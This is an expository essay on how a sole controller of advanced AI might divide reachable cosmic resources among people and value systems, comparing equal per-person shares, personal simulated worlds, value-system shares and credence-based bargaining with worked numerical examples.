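# Rules a sole controller of advanced AI could use to allocate resources among people and value systems

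## The choice a sole controller faces, and how to judge a rule

Advanced artificial intelligence could leave one decision-maker in control of nearly all the world's resources. Philosophers and AI governance researchers have begun to ask how a decision-maker that wanted to share these resources should divide them among people who disagree about what makes a future good. The proposed rules come from economics, voting theory and moral philosophy, and include equal shares for every person, shares for every moral outlook, a simulated bargain, a parliament of moral views, and a lottery.

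The controller is the single person, group or AI system that decides how all resources are used. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, treat this as the limiting case of growing concentration of wealth and influence, in which one nation, organisation or individual owns everything. They do not predict this outcome, but they argue that extreme concentration is more likely during a transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) than in ordinary times, for instance because whoever builds the first such system may gain a lead that nobody can contest. They add that a future with one overwhelmingly powerful actor could still be generous if that actor is generous. A controller that is generous, or at least willing to be, still has to choose a rule for allocating resources.

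### How much there is to share

Most of the resources are in space. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that probes from Earth could reach 10^18 to 10^20 stars, or roughly a hundred million to ten billion for every person now alive. They assume that no other civilisation has got there first, and that probes can travel between galaxies at a fair fraction of light speed and copy themselves on arrival.

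The estimate rests on calculations in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which found that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, rising to 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. If each galaxy held as many stars as the Milky Way, which the paper puts at about 250 billion, the half-speed probes would reach some 3 × 10^19 stars. Probes at 99% of light speed would reach about 10^21, so the range in Bostrom and colleagues is somewhat cautious. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the physical limit, for anything travelling at light speed, at about 20 billion galaxies containing 10^21 to 10^23 stars. The amount of reachable matter is proportional to the cube of the speed, so probes travelling at a tenth of light speed would reach a thousandth of that total.

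Uncertainty of several orders of magnitude about the total resources has only a limited effect on the choice of rule, because the rules allocate fractions of the total. The size of the total matters mainly for how small a fraction would satisfy people with modest wants.

The controller also does not have to hurry. The expansion of the universe puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume out of reach each year, and by Ord's figures a delay of 50 million years would lose about 1% of it. People who hope to benefit within their own lifetimes may not want to wait.

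### Satiable and linear values

People differ in what they want done with these resources and in how much of them they could use. A value system is a settled view of what makes outcomes better or worse, whether one person or a billion people hold it.

Some values are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can satisfy them fully or almost fully. Examples are wanting a long and comfortable life for one's family, or for everybody on Earth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output would pay for a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every human being once the economy had grown to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. That is about six doublings, which is very little compared with the resources of 10^18 stars. If a state could end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its output, giving that much instead of nothing would help the poor enormously, but raising the share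 to 1% or 10% would not help them much more.

A person has linear values if each additional unit of resources is worth as much to them as the last. A total utilitarian, who holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, would rate two galaxies of happy people twice as highly as one. Linear values need not be altruistic. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, gives two examples: a person who wants 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, and another who collects galaxies the way people collect stamps.

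Satiable and linear values can coexist with little loss to either. In one of Forethought's cases, most people want a good, recognisably human civilisation and get the Milky Way, while a minority of total utilitarians gets every other galaxy within reach. Both groups get a future close to the best they could have had. Two rival linear systems can't be reconciled this way, because more resources are always better by either system's standards, and a galaxy given to one is unavailable to the other. Much of the difficulty in choosing a rule comes from this conflict.

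No one knows how common linear values would be. Few people today care about distant galaxies. But a person can hold both satiable and linear values, and once the satiable ones are satisfied, any spare resources go to whatever is satisfied most slowly. Forethought suggests that great wealth and long reflection with AI help could both make linear values more common.

### Mixed use, moral trade and efficiency

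Rivals with linear values may still find a mixed use of resources, which serves both value systems at once, though neither as well as its own preferred use. For example, hedonists, who care only about bliss, and a group that prizes wisdom above everything might settle on one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

If two sides have equal resources, mixed use beats separate use when a unit in mixed use gives each side more than 50% of the value it would get from a unit of its own preferred use. Suppose the figure is 70% and each side has one unit. Separate use gives each side one unit's worth of value, while mixed use of both units gives each side 1.4. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), two linear value systems with equal resources can at most double what they get this way, and only if some single use is almost perfect by both their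 standards.

*Convergence and Compromise* argues that good mixed uses between linear systems are unlikely to be easy to find. If the best use on each view is very specific, a compromise will probably be poor on both. Similar outlooks may even make compromise harder. Two people who agree that worship is what matters, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

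Parties can also gain from moral trade, an exchange that each side thinks makes the world better by its own values. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives an example. Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, eats meat most days, and does not believe that animals matter morally. Without either changing their moral views, they agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty for as long as he keeps to a vegetarian diet.

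Ord plots the options open to two such people as points on a graph. The height of a point shows how good the option is on one party's moral view, and its distance to the right shows how good it is on the other's. An allocation is efficient (or Pareto optimal) when no other would be better for one party and worse for none. Willing traders will also reject anything worse than what they would have without a deal. That fallback, called the disagreement point, can greatly affect the outcome of a bargain.

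Efficiency is a weak requirement, because even giving everything to one linear value system satisfies it. Any other allocation would leave that system with less. Giving everything to a satiable system is usually wasteful, though, because others could use the resources it has no use for.

### Three choices inside every rule

Any rule for allocating resources must specify who or what receives a share. If the recipients are people, the rule must specify whether they include digital minds and people not yet born. If the recipients are value systems, both a system with one adherent and a system with a billion are recipients, and the rule must specify how to distinguish one system from another.

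A rule also sets how much weight each recipient gets. Equal weight is the obvious option, but a value system could instead get weight in proportion to its number of adherents, the controller's confidence that it is correct, or the wealth and power its adherents held beforehand.

The controller's remaining choice is whether to divide resources into private holdings, which recipients can use or trade as they like, or to put everything under one joint plan that takes the recipients' values as inputs. This choice gets less attention than the others and may matter as much. "Equal shares for everyone" could mean either eight billion separate estates or one plan in which eight billion people's values count equally.

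A joint plan can select a mixed use directly, whereas private owners must first find each other and agree. In a model in Forethought's essay on moral public goods (things many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them), the same ten billion people spend nothing on such goods when they act separately and 99% of their wealth when they coordinate. But a joint plan requires knowing what everyone values, and it leaves minorities dependent on the decision procedure. Under majority rule, as Forethought notes, the majority could ban something it cares little about and a minority cares about enormously. Private owners are less exposed to this risk.

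### Three tests

One way to judge a rule is by the behavior it would reward. People who can foresee or guess the rule will act on it long before any controller exists. For example, a rule that allocated resources in proportion to how much AI each person had owned beforehand would give people a reason to grab control of AI systems, and to spend less on making those systems safe if safety slowed them down.

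A second test is how recipients can game the rule once they know it. They might misreport what they value, split one value system into several that differ only in name, or copy themselves. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds with one vote each could copy themselves to win elections. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they value. This protects only against misreporting, so recipients could still game a strategyproof rule by copying themselves.

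The last test is how much of the attainable value the rule captures. Attainable value is the value, according to a given value system, of the best future the available resources could produce. The test has no neutral answer because attainable value can only be defined relative to a value system.

A small model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* shows that a future's score depends on whose values are used to judge it. Most people in the model are easygoing and care little about distant galaxies. Those galaxies go to two rarer types, both with values linear in resources: "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, and rivals whose aims are incompatible with theirs. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the model scores the future at B/(R + B) of its possible value, so three bodhisattvas and one rival give 75%. By the rival's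 values, the same future scores 25%. The essay explicitly defines "correct" values as the ones its author would endorse on reflection, so a reader with other values has no reason to accept 75% as the answer.

Forethought thinks people are unlikely to agree on which values are right, even with superintelligent advisers and plenty of time, so the controller may not be able to wait for agreement. If there are objective moral truths, they may strike most people as alien, and people might learn them without acting on them, or prefer not to learn them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have no particular reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what well-being is, and on which sizes and types of brain, or other physical structure, produce the most of it. Anyone more hopeful about agreement should find the choice of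 rule less important, since people who agree on values want resources used in the same way.

The remaining option is to score each rule separately by each value system. Adding the scores together would require a weight for each system, and the rules differ partly in how they set those weights.

### The running example

The rules can be compared on equal terms in a small example with 100 units of resources and 100 people, who between them hold three views, A, B and C. Each view's score is what it gets as a percentage of what it would get if it controlled all 100 units. The variables *a*, *b* and *c* are the units that go to each view's own preferred use, and *m* is the units that go to a mixed use that serves both B and C. These four amounts can total at most 100.

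| View | People | Kind of values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Satiable: has all it wants once 10 units are used its way | 10*a*, up to a maximum of 100 |
| B | 8 | Linear | *b* + 0.7*m* |
| C | 2 | Linear, with a different preferred use from B's | *c* + 0.7*m* |

The views in this example resemble those in *The value of moral diversity*, except that the two linear views here are partly compatible. The proportions are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If the 100 units stood for the galaxies that half-speed probes could reach, the whole Milky Way would be less than a millionth of one unit, so a view that one galaxy would satisfy would need far less than 10 units. Linear views are probably too common in the example as well; Forethought's own illustration has one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people. The example also assumes that people who hold one view don't mind what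 the others do with their resources. In reality they sometimes do, which makes threats possible.

For example, an allocation that follows no rule might give 10 units to A, 50 to B's own use, 30 to C's own use and 10 to mixed use. A then scores 100, B scores 57 and C scores 37. This is inefficient, because moving 30 of B's units and all 30 of C's into mixed use would raise B to 69 and C to 49 while leaving A at 100.

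## Equal shares for every person

The simplest rule gives each person the same amount. On a set date, the controller lists every person who qualifies. If the list has N names, each person becomes the private owner of 1/N of the resources within reach and can use that share as they like, within limits that are the same for everyone.

If the reachable stars were divided equally among the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today, each person would get between 120 million and 12 billion. A galaxy the size of the Milky Way has enough stars for about 2,000 of the smaller shares or 20 of the larger. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support something like 10^35 human lives over the remaining lifetime of the universe, or about 10^25 per share. They estimate that the same stars could instead support at least 10^58 digital minds in total.

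Two shares with the same number of stars can be unequal, because an owner can use nearby stars long before distant ones. The controller could give everyone a mix of near and distant stars, or assign locations by lottery.

### Who counts, and what owners may do

The definition doesn't specify the date on which people are counted. Bostrom and colleagues would give some benefit to everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence, and to anyone else it could harm. That would include a baby born the day before and might include a digital mind already running then. If companies were running millions of AI systems with a plausible claim to be persons, the list of recipients would differ a good deal from a census of humans.

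The controller must also decide what counts as one recipient. The Foresight Institute's *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations* describes an international conference that divided the radio bands for global communication by giving each entity one slot. Small nations received large amounts of bandwidth, which they could sell. This treated nations equally but gave small nations more bandwidth per person than large ones.

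Sources disagree about whether people should be allowed to sell their shares. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, has governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, people can trade claims on space for assets on Earth, and some buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 LessWrong essay, argues for banning such sales, as well as loans or thousand-year leases that would have the same effect. It cites post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

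The essay's main concern is length of life. People soon have as large a house as they want, but a thousand galaxies could keep a mind running for roughly a thousand times as long as one galaxy could. Somebody who sells their share before learning what a galaxy can be used for may be giving up most of the life they could have had. If that is right, even self-interested wants are harder to satisfy than they seem.

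A ban on sales blocks trades that both sides want. For a person with linear values, such trades may be the only way to get more than 1/N. The essay replies that the law already forbids some voluntary sales, including selling an organ or selling oneself into slavery, and that nearly everyone would eventually find a use for their share. It also mentions a milder measure that the AI Futures Project has suggested, a waiting period before anyone can sell. This would address sellers' ignorance and still allow later trades, so it looks better than a ban unless people would still sell for too little after waiting.

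Some exchanges would be hard to verify even if they were legal. In an example from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Earl on Earth agrees to spend resources on hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), and in return Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl. Earl can't tell from a distance what Andy's computers are running. If Andy cheats, Earl may not find out for 2 million years, and would have kept his own side of the deal all that time. Selling shares outright before anyone leaves Earth would avoid this problem.

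Inheritance may matter less than it does now. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that soon after superintelligence arrives, technology will keep ageing and local accidents from limiting human lifespans. Many of the first owners might then never die, and people born later would depend on gifts.

### Arguments for counting people equally

Bostrom and colleagues argue for universal benefit, meaning that everyone gets some share, on the grounds that AI developers expose everyone to risk. The transition to superintelligence has some chance of killing all human beings. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears this risk, though nobody asked for her consent. Fairness requires that people exposed to a risk by others get something in return. She can't be compensated if the transition kills her, so the compensation has to come in the futures that go well.

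They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for being exposed to a risk of harm, especially where nobody could compensate them for the harm itself. They warn that a careless version would discourage useful risk-taking, since experiments often benefit outsiders as well as endangering them.

This argument supports giving everyone a share, but it would support equal shares only if everyone's exposure to the risk were equally bad. A twenty-year-old has more years to lose than a ninety-year-old, and a dying person may gain from a hurried transition if it is their only hope of a cure. It is also hard to see why fair compensation for, say, a 10% chance of death should be 120 million stars. Compensation would guarantee everyone a minimum share but leave open how to allocate the remaining resources.

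A more direct argument for equal shares is that everyone has equal standing. Nobody alive made the distant galaxies or has ever used them, so no one has a better claim to them than anyone else. An unequal division would then favour some people for no reason, so the controller should divide them equally. A critic could say that the builders of the AI do have a better claim, since they made the galaxies reachable, but that claim is weaker if they risked everybody's lives to do it. A critic could also object that equal resources are a poor measure of equal treatment when one person has use for a billion stars and another for none.

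Self-interest also favors sharing widely, as long as nobody knows who will end up in control. Most people gain less from each additional unit of wealth, so Bostrom and colleagues conclude that nearly everyone should want a scheme that works like insurance and redistributes some of the gains. They think the same holds for power, since most people would rather be certain of running their own life than accept a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of having no power at all. The argument doesn't apply to people with linear values, who should be indifferent between a certain 1% of the galaxies and a 1% chance of all of them.

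Equal shares also spare the controller from judging what people value. A rule that takes values as inputs requires the controller to find out what they are, decide where one value system ends and another begins, and weigh them against each other. A mistake or prejudice at any of these steps would affect the whole future. The controller needs only a list of persons to divide resources equally. The rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their values, because nobody reports them. The controller must still decide which minds are persons and what owners may not do.

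In the running example, each of the 100 people gets one unit. A's 90 members hold 90 units but need only 10, so A scores 100 and 80 of its units go unused. B's 8 members score 8, and C's 2 members score 2. Exchange could put A's unused units to use.

### A separate world for each person

Each person's share could be a simulated universe instead of a region of space, as Yampolskiy (2019) proposed in *Personal Universes*. He divides the problem of aligning AI with humanity into finding out what each person values, combining those values in a way acceptable to all, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks combining them is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. Giving each person their own universe would remove the need to combine them.

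A superintelligent AI would run each world, keep adjusting it to its owner's values, and make it detailed enough that the owner could not tell it from reality. Owners could live there as software, which would let them keep backups and undo actions they regretted, or they could stay in their biological bodies while robots looked after them. People could visit each other's worlds. They could also share a world if they agreed on values that suited them all, though it would then match each person's own values less closely. Yampolskiy would give people who share a world a right to "divorce".

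The scheme would need only a small share of the available resources. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that the energy in our galactic supercluster could support trillions of simulated universes, more than a hundred for every person alive. This makes the scheme very attractive for satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy.

Yampolskiy goes too far in calling it strictly better for every agent that doesn't want others to get less of what they value. For a total utilitarian, a simulated crowd without feelings adds no value. Someone who wants cruelty to end everywhere doesn't get that from a world where it only seems to have ended. Yampolskiy suggests that users should probably forget they are in a simulation, so that they don't feel that nothing around them is real. Forgetting might make the utilitarian feel better, but it wouldn't produce any of the happiness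 they wanted. In the running example, B and C would presumably want their units used in the real world.

The more serious objection is that an owner could mistreat the inhabitants. Yampolskiy allows an owner to be a king, a slave or a malevolent actor, and doesn't require a private world to be fair or free of suffering. This does no harm if he is right that the other inhabitants can be characters that behave like people but experience nothing. But nobody knows whether such characters could be as realistic as he has in mind. A convincing victim would have to react like a person in every way the owner could check, and the more closely it did so, the harder it would be to rule out that it felt something. Some cruel owners might also insist on victims who really suffer.

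Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computations that are wrong in themselves, for instance because they contain sentient minds that someone is mistreating. They point out that such minds could be hard to notice, since a being inside a processor may have no face or voice to show distress. A single owner might also need very few resources to create vast numbers of them and run them fast, and so could cause a great deal of suffering in a short time.

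A controller could forbid owners from simulating existing people without their consent. This would protect a hated public figure from millions of private acts of revenge, but it would not protect a being that an owner invents, because that being cannot refuse before it exists.

Private worlds made of real star systems raise the same difficulty. A ruler could create suffering on an astronomical scale, and neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years. If defence is easier than attack in space, as it may be, they could do little to stop it. Forethought argues that with billions of galaxies, each containing millions of settled systems, some systems will almost certainly go wrong even if the chance in any one is very low. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony and enforce a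 short code: respect property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical suffering. The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts such as the one between Earl and Andy.

Forethought lists serious drawbacks: a bad code could last forever, a bug shared by all the nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once, and the surveillance would have to be extensive. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the code. A sole controller is well placed to impose such a code because it can attach conditions before handing over any resources. But it would have to define mistreatment and inspect private computers for it, which would require some of the value judgments that equal shares had seemed to avoid.

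### People who do not exist yet

Dividing resources equally among people alive today gives nothing to anyone born later, and later people could vastly outnumber present ones. Critics object that the rule makes the present generation permanent oligarchs. Everyone born later would live on property that somebody else owned, and the values people happened to hold on the date of division would keep shaping the universe.

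One reply is that present people have every reason to use resources as they think best, including by caring for future people only as much as they actually do. Those who want future people to have more can give from their own shares. Demanding that others contribute too would take resources from them for a moral view they don't hold, and they may do the same in return.

The critics answer that if you did not know whether you would be born early or late, you would never agree to give everything to the early people. Defenders of the rule see no reason to decide as if they didn't know. Later people may differ systematically from us, for example because someone has redesigned them, so being born early and being born late may not be interchangeable. If there is a sound argument for giving future people more, a superintelligent adviser working for a present owner would find it, and the owner could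 act on it then.

I think the dispute comes down to whether a claim to resources depends on existing when the controller divides them.

The argument from risk leaves out people born later, since nobody endangered them in the same way, although Bostrom and colleagues' wording covers anyone the transition could harm. The argument from equal standing does cover them, because people alive now did not make the galaxies and so have no greater claim to them than someone born in a thousand years.

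Relying on owners' generosity to provide for future people also leaves the owners who don't share far richer than everyone else, even if most owners do share. Suppose 100 founders each own 1% of everything. Ninety of them pool their holdings and divide them equally with everyone born later, and the other ten keep theirs. When the population reaches 10,000, each of the ten still has 1%, while each of the other 9,990 people has about 0.009%, less than a hundredth as much.

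A controller could instead hold some resources back for later. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process. It also reports that the AI 2040 team floated releasing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Later rounds would include people who don't exist yet and give everyone a chance to correct earlier mistakes. A commenter on the essay pointed out a weakness, which is that people could clone themselves before the next round to gain more shares.

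### Copying

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why copying is a problem for equal treatment. Anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and digital minds whose work pays for more hardware can keep multiplying. Their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries.

The copies would also have a strong claim to equal treatment. Shulman and Bostrom draw on two principles of non-discrimination, under which beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they came into existence. A copy of a person on the list would then seem to deserve whatever the original gets.

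Digital minds are also likely to need less energy to stay alive. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so a digital mind would need 1/120 as much energy as a human. Suppose a fund pays out 1,000 units a year in equal stipends to 100 people, and a human needs 1 unit a year to survive. Each person gets 10 units. If digital copies raise the number of claimants to 1,000, each gets 1 unit, just enough for a human. Any more copies push the humans below subsistence, but the stipend is still enough for a digital mind until the number of claimants passes 120,000.

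Humans would still lose out if money were distributed according to benefit rather than equally. It would go wherever it bought the most life, so a sum that could give a human one more day would instead give a digital mind another year.

Shares of a fixed stock behave in the same way if the list stays open. Suppose that in the running example C adds 98 copies of its members before the division. C now has 100 of the 198 people and gets the same fraction of the stock, so its score rises from 2 to about 50. B's score falls from 8 to about 4. A still scores 100, because its 90 members hold about 45 units and need only 10, so at first A has no reason to object. If C adds more than 800 copies in total, A's holdings fall below 10 units and its score starts to drop. B can defend itself only by copying too, and both will then spend resources on copies that they might otherwise have spent on what they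 value.

Votes are just as easy to manufacture, which matters if people hold equal votes over one joint plan instead of separate shares. Copies may all vote as the original does. Bostrom and colleagues add that a digital mind could create surrogates, cheaper minds designed to meet the eligibility rules and share its voting preferences. They describe a trilemma for society. It can deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds equivalent to humans in function and experience. It can restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote. Or it can let voting power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for the most surrogates, which wastes resources and sidelines the poor.

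Under their suggested remedy, votes are no longer equal. An initial population receives votes, and whenever a voter creates a new eligible being, whether a copy, a surrogate or a biological child, the two of them split the voter's vote. Each "clan" then keeps the same total however fast it grows. Shares can be split the same way. C's 100 members would then have 2 units between them, and C would still score 2.

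Fixing the number of shares at the start provides this protection but makes individuals unequal. Each of C's members would own 0.02 units, a fiftieth of what a member of A owns, and C's 98 new members did not choose to be copies. Biological children would be in the same position, so a large family's descendants would each have less than a small family's. Critics of the present generation's privilege object to fixing the shares in this way. Later people would depend on their ancestors for resources unless the controller also gave them equal shares, which would reward copying.

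Restricting reproduction avoids some of this. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to create a new mind should first set aside enough to guarantee it an adequate life. A society with a growing economy could also allow some "free" offspring, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. Shulman and Bostrom also mention bonds and quotas, and argue that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, human societies would surely limit how many they made. Limits that people would accept for themselves in that situation may be acceptable for digital minds. An endowment requirement prevents poverty but not vote-buying, since a rich person can afford to endow many voters.

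In reply to the commenter, the LessWrong essayist proposed counting all clones as one entity. People could still create surrogates, new minds that share their maker's aims without being clones. Clones can also grow apart until they are plainly different people. The essayist would treat forcibly aligning one's offspring with oneself as a rights violation, but a controller would find it hard to distinguish this from an ordinary upbringing. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the economist Robin Hanson's idea of giving more votes to digital minds that run faster. This would stop people from gaining votes by running many slow, cheap copies, but it would favour minds rich enough to run on fast computers.

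Shulman and Bostrom's compromise does not give every person an equal share. They consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently and 0.01% to humans, and suggest that ordinary humans might find this at least 90% as good as having everything.

Closing the list of recipients on a date known in advance also lets people gain shares by adding recipients before that date. Having more children is a slow way to do this and may not matter much if the transition is only years away. But if digitally copying people becomes possible before the division, people could add recipients quickly, so the controller would do better to use a date that had already passed when anyone first heard of the rule.

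## Shares for every value system

If every value system received one share, however many people held it, copying people would not increase any system's share. Under such a rule, the controller lists the value systems that qualify, gives each a weight, and divides the resources in proportion to the weights. Each system's trustees, who could be its adherents or an AI acting for them, then use its share as the system recommends or trade with other trustees.

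### How much weight each system gets

The simplest option is to give every value system equal weight. In the running example, A, B and C each get 33.3 units. A needs only 10, so it scores 100 and leaves 23.3 units unused, while B and C score 33.3 each. C's two members score as high as B's eight, and far above the 2 they scored under equal shares per person. Equal weight protects small minorities, but it also gives a value system with one believer as much as a religion with two billion.

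The controller could instead weight each system by its number of adherents. A then gets 90 units, B 8 and C 2, as if each person had received a share. But people who own their shares can change their minds about how to use them, whereas a value system keeps its share even if its adherents abandon it. Many people also hold more than one value system, and the controller would have to decide how to divide each such person's weight among them.

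The weights could instead follow the controller's credence in each system, which is how likely it thinks the system is to be right. Suppose it gives C a 60% chance, although only two people hold that view, A 20%, and B 10%. The remaining 10% goes to D, a view that nobody holds, perhaps because a superintelligent adviser has just worked it out.

| Weighting | Units for A | Units for B | Units for C | Units for D |
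|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, among views that somebody holds | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Equal, with D included | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| By number of adherents | 90 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| By the controller's credence | 20 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

C gets 30 times as much when shares are set by credence as when they are set by number of adherents. D gets nothing unless the controller counts views without adherents. Counting them would be hard to combine with equal weights because the list of possible views is endless. For example, one view might value purple stars and another green ones. Weighting by credence can handle an endless list because credences add up to 100% however many views there are.

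The best weighting depends on why the controller wants to share. If it thinks people have a claim to see their values count, the number of adherents matters, whatever the controller thinks of their values. If it shares because it might be wrong about what is good, the natural weight for each value system is the controller's credence that it is right. But a controller that was 99% sure of its own view would then leave 1% for everyone else. And if there are no moral truths, a credence can only be a guess about what the controller would value after more reflection, and other people have no obvious reason to defer to that.

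### Dividing resources by credence

Credence weights have the most developed theory behind them, but philosophers devised it for one person deciding what to do when unsure which moral theory is right. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd 2022) describes a banker who plans to give most of her earnings to charity. She has 60% credence in a theory on which global health is by far the best cause, and 40% in a theory that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Lloyd finds it intuitive that she should split the money 60/40.

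To get this result, Lloyd imagines an agent for each theory who is certain that the theory is true. The agents own the banker's money in proportion to her credences in their theories. They can spend it as they like or make contracts with each other, and the banker should carry out their combined choices. Here neither agent has anything to offer the other, so 60% goes to health and 40% to climate.

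Under the main rival approaches, she would give everything to health. Under one, she follows whichever theory she thinks most likely. Under another, maximising expected choiceworthiness, she scores each option on each theory and picks the option with the highest average score, weighted by her credences. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar for its own cause is worth five times as much as a dollar for the other. Giving *h*% to health then scores 100 + 4*h* on the health theory and 500 − 4*h* on the other, and the weighted average is 260 + 0.8*h*, which is highest when *h* is 100. A controller that reasoned this way could leave a value system with nothing even if it thought the system 40% likely to be right.

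*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) defends a similar approach called internal bargaining. It builds on *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), which modelled moral theories as bargainers. Plant's sub-agents also own resources in proportion to credence. If they have the same priority, all the money goes to it. If their priorities are unrelated, the money is split between them. If their priorities conflict, they may do better by trading.

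*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives an example of how much the outcome can depend on trade. Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. Giving all her savings to a fertility charity is worth +10 on the first theory and −10 on the second. Giving them to a contraception charity is worth −10 on the first and +10 on the second, and buying malaria nets is worth +3 on both. If each theory's agent spends half the money on its favourite charity, the effects cancel and both agents score 0. If they agree to buy nets instead, each scores 3. But without a contract, each agent scores higher by funding its favourite charity, whatever the other does.

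If a controller only handed out shares, rival value systems could waste them undoing each other's work, so it should at least enforce their contracts. Even then, they might not trade. Plant points out that if one agent has £1,000 and an opponent has £1, the richer agent may prefer to let the other undo a little of its work than trade.

Plant also suggests that when the agents can't divide a choice between them, the stronger one might overpower the weaker one, but expects this to be rare because the loser could refuse to cooperate later. A controller that divides everything once can't rely on the threat of later refusal, so it would have to protect small shares itself.

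An advantage of this approach is that a theory can't dominate just because it treats the stakes as enormous. Suppose a donor has almost no faith in a religion that values saving one soul astronomically more than saving one life. Maximising expected choiceworthiness may still require the donor to give everything to missionaries. Under internal bargaining, the religion gets a tiny share because the donor's credence in it is tiny. Trustees dealing with a controller would likewise gain nothing by exaggerating how much their values matter.

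The rule is just as insensitive to stakes that really are higher, which critics may reasonably count against it. Lloyd considers replacing a theory with a version on which every choice matters a hundred times as much, and accepts that this would change nothing. He defends this by arguing that no common scale exists for comparing stakes between theories. Suppose the world's population rises from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. This is an improvement to someone who cares about total happiness and a loss to someone who cares about the average. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the change matters 12 billion times as much to the first person as to the second, which is absurd. Lloyd argues that any other exchange rate gives an equally implausible answer in some other case.

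The rule can also waste resources, and identifying this waste requires no comparison between theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who is fairly confident in a common-sense morality that lets him spend his savings on his dream car, but has some credence in a theory that requires him to buy malaria nets instead. The common-sense agent is indifferent between the car and the nets, and the other agent has nothing to offer it, so George may buy either with the common-sense share. Similarly, A leaves 23.3 units idle in the running example. A's trustees would lose nothing by giving them away, but they have no reason to do so. The controller could prevent this waste by taking back unused resources and redistributing them. If B and C got equal parts, each would score 45.

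Another objection is that people don't divide resources in proportion to probability when they are uncertain about facts, because the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Lloyd replies that moral uncertainty is different. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect luck to average out, but a moral theory that is right about one choice is right about every other choice of the same kind, so the risk of following the wrong theory doesn't average out. The objection also matters less to a controller that aims to be fair to people with different values, since it isn't trying to pick the values that are right.

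Some choices are all or nothing. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving the first theory a 10% chance of determining the choice. One of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Stars are easier to divide, but a controller would also face some all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to forbid the creation of suffering minds everywhere.

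A person's credences also change. Lloyd argues that what someone should do now depends on the credences they have now, so a theory they have abandoned should lose its claims to resources. A controller that gives galaxies away permanently can't correct the shares later, so it has a strong reason to reflect first.

Plant worries that an agent who expected to lose credence would oppose further study. Lloyd's agents would welcome it because each is certain that study will prove it right, though real trustees may be less sure of themselves. In one of Lloyd's cases, a compromise is worth 900 to each of two agents and full control is worth 1,000, so each would give up as much as 100 in value to consult an infallible oracle.

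### Where one value system ends and another begins

If each value system gets equal weight, the controller has to count systems, and people can raise the count by splitting theirs. In the running example, suppose B's eight members register as three sects. Each of the five systems now gets 20 units, so B's members hold 60 in total, while A and C drop to 20 each. A still scores 100, so its members have no reason to object yet.

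If B then splits into eight sects and C into two, there are 11 systems with 9.1 units each. B's sects get 73 units in total, C's get 18, and A's share falls to 9. A's members can protect themselves only by splitting too. Once every person is a sect of one, each has one unit, so a rule meant to share among value systems has become equal shares for every person. If one person could register several systems, the splitting would continue beyond that point.

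Splitting a value system into several need not be dishonest. Some consequentialists judge each act by its results and others judge general rules by theirs, and nothing settles whether these are two value systems or two versions of one. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) notes that most ethical theories have countless variants. Two versions of a theory may agree on every case until somebody thinks of a case where they differ, so a controller that looks for finer differences will keep finding them.

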